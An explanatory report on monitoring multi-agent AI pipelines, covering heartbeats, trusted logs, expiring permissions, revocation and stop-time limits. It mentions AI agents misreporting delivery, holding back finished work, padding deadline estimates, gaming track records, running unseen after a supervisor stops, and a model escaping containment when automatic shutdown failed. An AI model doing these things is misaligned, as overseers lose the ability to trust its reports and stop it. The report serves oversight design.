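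The theorems assume that honest members always respond promptly, so a period is unreliable only when messages are late. But an honest AI agent may respond late because its model provider is slow. If votes depend on model calls, a period is reliable only if every honest agent's call finishes in time. If each agent is too slow in 5% of periods, independently of the others, then 19% of periods are unreliable with 4 agents. With 14 agents, 51% are unreliable, and nobody can prove who is to blame. Ordinary programs rather than model calls should therefore handle the evidence, as with warnings and signed promises.

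A long window also hides how bad a single morning was. A 78-minute outage, like Anthropic's on 23 November 2026, takes up about 5% of a day but 65% of the two hours between 08:00 and 10:00. The method could show that a research agent has been withholding work for weeks, but not why the table was missing on a particular day.

The biggest obstacle to proving blame is that a pipeline usually has only one agent for each role. If the research agent reports that it sent the table and the analyst reports that it never arrived, one of them is wrong, but the publishing agent cannot tell which because it did not see the exchange. Adding more analysts would provide more accounts to compare, but they would cost more and might share the same errors.

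Signed receipts solve part of this problem. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a design in which validators sign a receipt for every vote they get. If a validator then leaves an acknowledged vote out of its block, the receipt and the block together prove the omission, as long as the receipt names the vote. In the same way, an analyst that signs for version 3 of the table at 09:58 cannot claim at noon that it never received it. But an analyst that plans to deny delivery can refuse to sign, and the research agent then cannot prove that it delivered the table.

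An outside recorder closes this gap. The review also covers Babylon, a design in which validators accused of stalling must publish their votes on a separate blockchain that dates every entry. Any validator whose vote does not appear there within a grace period loses part of its deposit. A pipeline could use a simpler version, a log that has its own clock and that no agent can alter. The research agent would deliver the table to the log, and the analyst would collect it from there. Cheng and colleagues note that their limits do not apply to trusted monitors, because the limits hold only when members cannot observe each other's links.

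To assign a missed deadline, the log would have to answer several questions:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the agent promise? | The signed promise, with its version number and time zone |
| Did it have what it needed to start? | The recorded arrival time of its inputs |
| Did it deliver on time? | The dated entry for the table, or the lack of one |
| Could it reach the log? | Heartbeats from the agent's program just before and after the deadline |
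| Was the model provider slow? | The start and end times of each model call, recorded outside the agent |
| Was the work complete? | The result of the test that both sides agreed on |

If the log has heartbeats from 09:59 and 10:01 but no table, a broken connection probably wasn't the cause. If it also shows that every model call finished within seconds, the provider wasn't the cause either. This arrangement doesn't need an honest majority, but everyone has to trust the recorder. The recorder must also log its own outages, because if it goes down at 09:50, a missing entry at 10:00 doesn't prove that the table was late.

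Even a complete log may not show whether a late agent had a hard task or worked slowly on purpose. The parties can avoid this question by agreeing in advance who is liable for each recorded cause of delay. For example, the research agent's owner could be liable for any late table unless the log shows late inputs or an outage at the provider. The analyst's owner then has to prove only that the table was not in the log at 10:00.

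## What can an overseer learn from a schedule?

A log of promises and deliveries can help explain afterwards why a table was late, but an overseer (a person or program responsible for a group of agents) usually wants to know about a problem while there is still time to act. Timing promises make this harder because they replace messages that an overseer could have read. In the example pipeline, they cut the morning's messages from 144 to four. An overseer who reads only those four learns nothing about the research agent between its promise at 08:00 and the deadline at 10:00.

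Closer monitoring can fill this gap, but it uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A heartbeat takes almost none by comparison, but it shows only that a program is running.

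### How long a failure can stay hidden

Suppose the research agent sends a heartbeat every 10 minutes, and the overseer's software raises an alarm when two in a row are missing. If the agent crashes just after its 09:00 heartbeat, it misses the 09:10 and 09:20 heartbeats and the alarm comes at 09:20, 20 minutes after the crash, plus any grace period for slow delivery. If the agent crashes just before 09:10, the alarm comes after about 10 minutes. In either case, 12 extra messages between 08:00 and 10:00 give the overseer at least 40 minutes' warning that the table will not arrive.

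The software waits for a second miss because healthy agents sometimes send late heartbeats. Suppose each heartbeat has an independent 1% chance of being late, and the overseer watches a thousand agents that together send 144,000 heartbeats a day. The chance that two heartbeats in a row are late is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the overseer gets about 14 false alarms a day. The table shows the effect of other settings, ignoring any grace period.

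| Interval (minutes) | Misses before an alarm | Longest time unseen (minutes) | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.014 |

If two of the thousand agents crash each day, the 14 false alarms mean that only one alarm in eight is real. Switching to one-minute heartbeats under the same two-miss rule finds crashes ten times sooner but produces ten times as many false alarms. With a four-miss rule, one-minute heartbeats appear to find crashes sooner and produce fewer false alarms than the original schedule, but they require ten times as many messages.

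This advantage disappears if late heartbeats come in groups. Suppose each agent spends 1% of its day in ten-minute slow spells, during which every heartbeat is late. The thousand agents have about 1,440 such spells a day. Each one delays ten one-minute heartbeats in a row, so the four-miss rule produces about 1,440 false alarms a day instead of one every ten weeks. Ten-minute heartbeats with the two-miss rule produce very few, because a spell usually delays only one of them. An overseer should therefore measure how long ordinary delays last and set the alarm to wait longer than that, whatever the interval between heartbeats.

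### Signals at the start, at the end and from the result

An overseer can ask for a signal when a scheduled run starts, a signal when it ends, or a check of what it produced, with each catching failures that the previous one misses.

| What goes wrong | Start signal | End signal | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler or the whole machine is down | Missing | Missing | Fails |
| The model provider rejects every request | Arrives | Missing | Fails |
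| The agent gets stuck halfway | Arrives | Missing | Fails |
| The agent reports "done" but the file is empty | Arrives | Arrives | Fails |
| The file looks right but the figures are wrong | Arrives | Arrives | May pass |

An account from November 2026 illustrates the second row. It is unconfirmed and comes from a single source, an AI agent that runs on the small operator's system it describes. In late October, a model provider began rejecting every request from three of the system's four groups of scheduled runs because of a usage limit. Over nine days, 182 runs failed without an alarm. The scheduler started each of them on time, so start signals would have looked healthy. Successful runs normally emailed a report, but nobody noticed that the emails had stopped. The first run to succeed after the outage found the failures in the scheduler's records.

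The operator's system now has an ordinary program that reads these records every hour and emails the operator after three failures within three hours. Applied to the old records, this rule would have raised an alarm about four hours after the first failure. But the program depends on the same scheduler as the agents, so it cannot report that the scheduler or machine has stopped. For that, a second program on another machine would have to raise an alarm when it receives no messages.

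An end signal is therefore useful only if something reacts when it is missing. It also adds little to the start signal if the program around the model sends it whenever a run ends, even when the provider has rejected the first request. In the October outage, a rejected request ended a run about four seconds after it began, so an alarm for unusually short runs would also have caught the problem.

Checking the result is the strongest of the three tests but the hardest to design. Ordinary code can check a table's date and row count, but not whether an analyst's conclusions are sound. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the agent should split the task into smaller parts until each can pass or fail a definite test. For long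 or critical tasks, the paper also recommends monitoring the process, including intermediate results and the resources used, because a check at the end may come too late.

### Permissions that run out

An alarm works only if somebody responds, but a permission that expires unless the overseer renews it can stop an agent even if nobody responds or the agent is out of reach. It works like the leases described earlier, but it protects against the agent's own actions instead of keeping a shared file consistent. For example, the website could accept posts from the publishing agent only while the agent holds a permission that the overseer must renew every few minutes.

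Permissions that need regular renewal can help with agents that nobody supervises any more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that starts sub-agents and then shuts down, leaving them running unseen. If their permissions depend on renewals from the supervisor, the sub-agents lose access soon after it stops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent a lasting identity but only narrow, short-lived authority, and lists task completion among the reasons to withdraw that authority.

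The length of a permission limits how long an agent can continue after the overseer stops renewing it. Suppose a thousand agents each send six emails a minute and renew their permissions halfway through each term.

| Length of permission | Most emails one agent can still send | Renewals a day, all agents | Longest renewal outage that stops no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 2,880,000 | 30 seconds |
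| 10 minutes | 60 | 288,000 | 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 360 | 48,000 | 30 minutes |

Short permissions reduce the damage a bad agent can do, but they also mean that a brief fault in the renewal service can stop every healthy agent. The time limit restarts at each renewal, so if software renews permissions automatically, an agent that misbehaves while sending normal heartbeats can keep its access indefinitely. The total exposure is the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do, plus the time left on the permission. Requiring a fresh check of the agent's work before each renewal can shorten the time needed to notice and decide.

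Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. If the research agent loses access while it is replacing yesterday's table, it may leave a file that mixes old and new figures. If the publishing agent loses access after posting but before recording the post, its replacement may publish the same report again. Stopping an agent that serves several teams can also interrupt work unrelated to the problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that withdraws one team's authorisation but keeps a shared agent's access as long as another, independent authorisation remains valid. A designer can reduce the risk of mixed files and duplicate reports by warning the agent and blocking new steps before its permission expires, so that it has time to finish or undo the current step.

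Expiry also does not stop work the agent has already passed on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an overseer cancels a task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, so another worker can still carry out the action. Similarly, if the publishing agent added the noon post to the website's queue at 11:50, the post could still appear at 12:00 even if the agent's permission ended at 11:55.

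Zhu and Wang's solution is to have every service that can carry out an action reject requests made under the old permission, and to account for every message already on its way. The overseer then gets one of three answers: stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate. An indeterminate answer never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed. Expiry counts as evidence of a stop only if the clock is trustworthy and the clock error and delivery time have known limits. In their tests, late actions went through when the overseer only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission. Services blocked them when they also enforced the withdrawal. All 17 outcomes matched the predictions, but the test was small and used no real outside services.

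The problem also occurs in widely used software. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that cancelled or timed-out work could still take effect. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs. A task that sent heartbeats received the order to cancel and stopped in time, while the same task without heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation. Heartbeats can therefore give the overseer a regular chance to reply "stop", as well as report that a program is running.

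### A published limit on stopping time

OpenAI has made a timing promise about oversight. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for tracking and stopping models in research halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system goes down, model output also stops, much as it would if a permission had expired. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 overview of its safeguards, gives the same limit.

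The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the model. In August 2026, OpenAI also published targets for the earlier steps. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. Together with the 35 seconds, these limits allow just over an hour, nearly all of it for issuing the alert and deciding whether to pause.

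An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI published the 35-second limit, shows how much the steps can vary. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report, so this case is better documented than the 182 failed runs.

| Step | OpenAI's published limit | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
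| Respond to the alert | 30 minutes to rule out a serious problem or pause | A person acknowledged it after 3 minutes |
| Stop the model | 35 seconds from the decision (published in November) | Automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours |

An overseer who tracked only how quickly alerts arrived would have counted this as a success. The person who acknowledged the alert also needed confirmation that the run had ended. A ten-minute permission could have limited the delay if the system had stopped renewing it when that person responded. The run would then have lost its access within 28 minutes of the problem starting, instead of after nearly three hours. This assumes the expiry would have worked when the automatic shutdown did not, so the two would need to rely on separate systems.

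A company's promise to stop a model within 35 seconds of a halt order still leaves a model that writes 80 tokens a second time to produce up to 2,800 more, enough for several commands. Halting the model's output also does not cancel a command that another system has already accepted. To judge whether the company keeps its promise, an outside overseer would need the time of each halt order and the time of the last output after it, including from drills.

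### Records of duties and deadlines

Several recent proposals would give overseers a record of what each agent may do and what it owes to others. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a website or another agent be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person that agent acts for, and which actions that person has allowed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a signed permission for an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two stated times. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also includes time limits among its types of delegation, covering both when the delegation expires and when the agent may first act.

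Related records already exist for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt. An overseer can compare the authorisation with the receipt to check whether the agent bought what the user had approved.

Most of these time limits restrict when an agent may act, which is different from a promise to deliver. If the research agent's access to a database ends at 10:00, the analyst can't infer from that when the table will be ready. To find late work, an overseer also needs the delivery time in the record.

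Tomašev and colleagues would add duties of this kind. Before work starts, the two sides would agree how often the working agent reports its progress. Their contract could also name a backup agent, which would take over automatically if the first one failed to prove by a set time that it had reached a checkpoint. An agent that passes part of its task to another would monitor that second agent and send a signed report up the chain, because the original client often cannot monitor the second agent itself. A permanent record would show how well each agent had kept its deadlines, though Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. They also warn that automatic takeovers could pass a task back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest a waiting period to prevent this.

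*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a contract written as a program that checks whether the finished work meets the agreed terms. If the work fails, the program withholds payment and alerts the overseers. An AI judge would assess results that ordinary code cannot, but a judge built on the same model as the worker may make the same mistakes.

These are proposals, and the best experimental evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' tests of commitment records. They measured task scores and what agents did when a tool returned an error. With GPT-5.4, agents using the records reported every error, changed course after 99% of them, and solved or worked around the problem in 67% of those cases. Agents in a competing system, GPTSwarm, reported 95% of errors and changed course just as often, but succeeded only 32.5% of the time. An overseer who only counted reports would have rated the two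 systems almost equally.

The researchers also tested their system's monitor on records of other agents' work. With GPT-5.4, it scored 66 out of 100 at identifying the agent responsible for a failure, but only 15 at identifying both the agent and the error. In a test with a much smaller model, it caught 82% of harmful runs, and a third of its alarms were false. About half of the runs in that test were harmful, so the published figures imply that it flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if only 1% of runs were harmful, about one alarm in fifty would be real. Such a monitor could help choose which runs to examine further, but it would stop far too much good work if it could halt runs by itself.

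There seems to be no published experiment on whether deadlines in commitment records help an overseer find problems sooner.

### What a kept deadline does not show

If a table appears in the folder at 09:58, the overseer knows that the research agent produced a file in time. The file may still be empty, out of date or wrong. A result check can catch an empty or outdated file, but to catch wrong figures, somebody has to compare at least some of them with their source. The overseer should wait until after the delivery to choose which figures to check, so that the agent cannot prepare only those.

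A kept deadline also does not show how the agent spent its time. If the table took 20 minutes and the agent had 120, the other 100 are unaccounted for. The agent may have checked its work, done something nobody asked for, or slept until the deadline, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when told to fill a period. Records of its model calls and tool use, kept outside the agent, can show whether it was idle or busy, but the overseer has to read some of them to find out what a busy agent was doing. A generous deadline therefore gives the agent more time that the overseer has to account for.

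Punctuality does not show that an agent's original estimate was honest, because an agent that always allows itself far too much time will nearly always be on time. A perfect record can even be a warning sign. If an agent is supposed to promise times that it expects to meet in 90% of runs, it should miss about five deadlines in fifty. If the runs are independent, the chance that it misses none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An agent with such a record is probably promising later times than it should, although the cause may be a bad forecast rather than a deliberate misreport.

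The overseer can learn more from when an agent finishes its jobs than from the share of deadlines it meets. If most jobs are ready long before they are due, the promises allow more time than the agent needs. If nearly all of them arrive in the last few minutes, whatever their size, the agent may be stretching its work or holding back finished results. To find out which, the overseer can set different deadlines for similar jobs and compare when the agent stops making changes with when it delivers.
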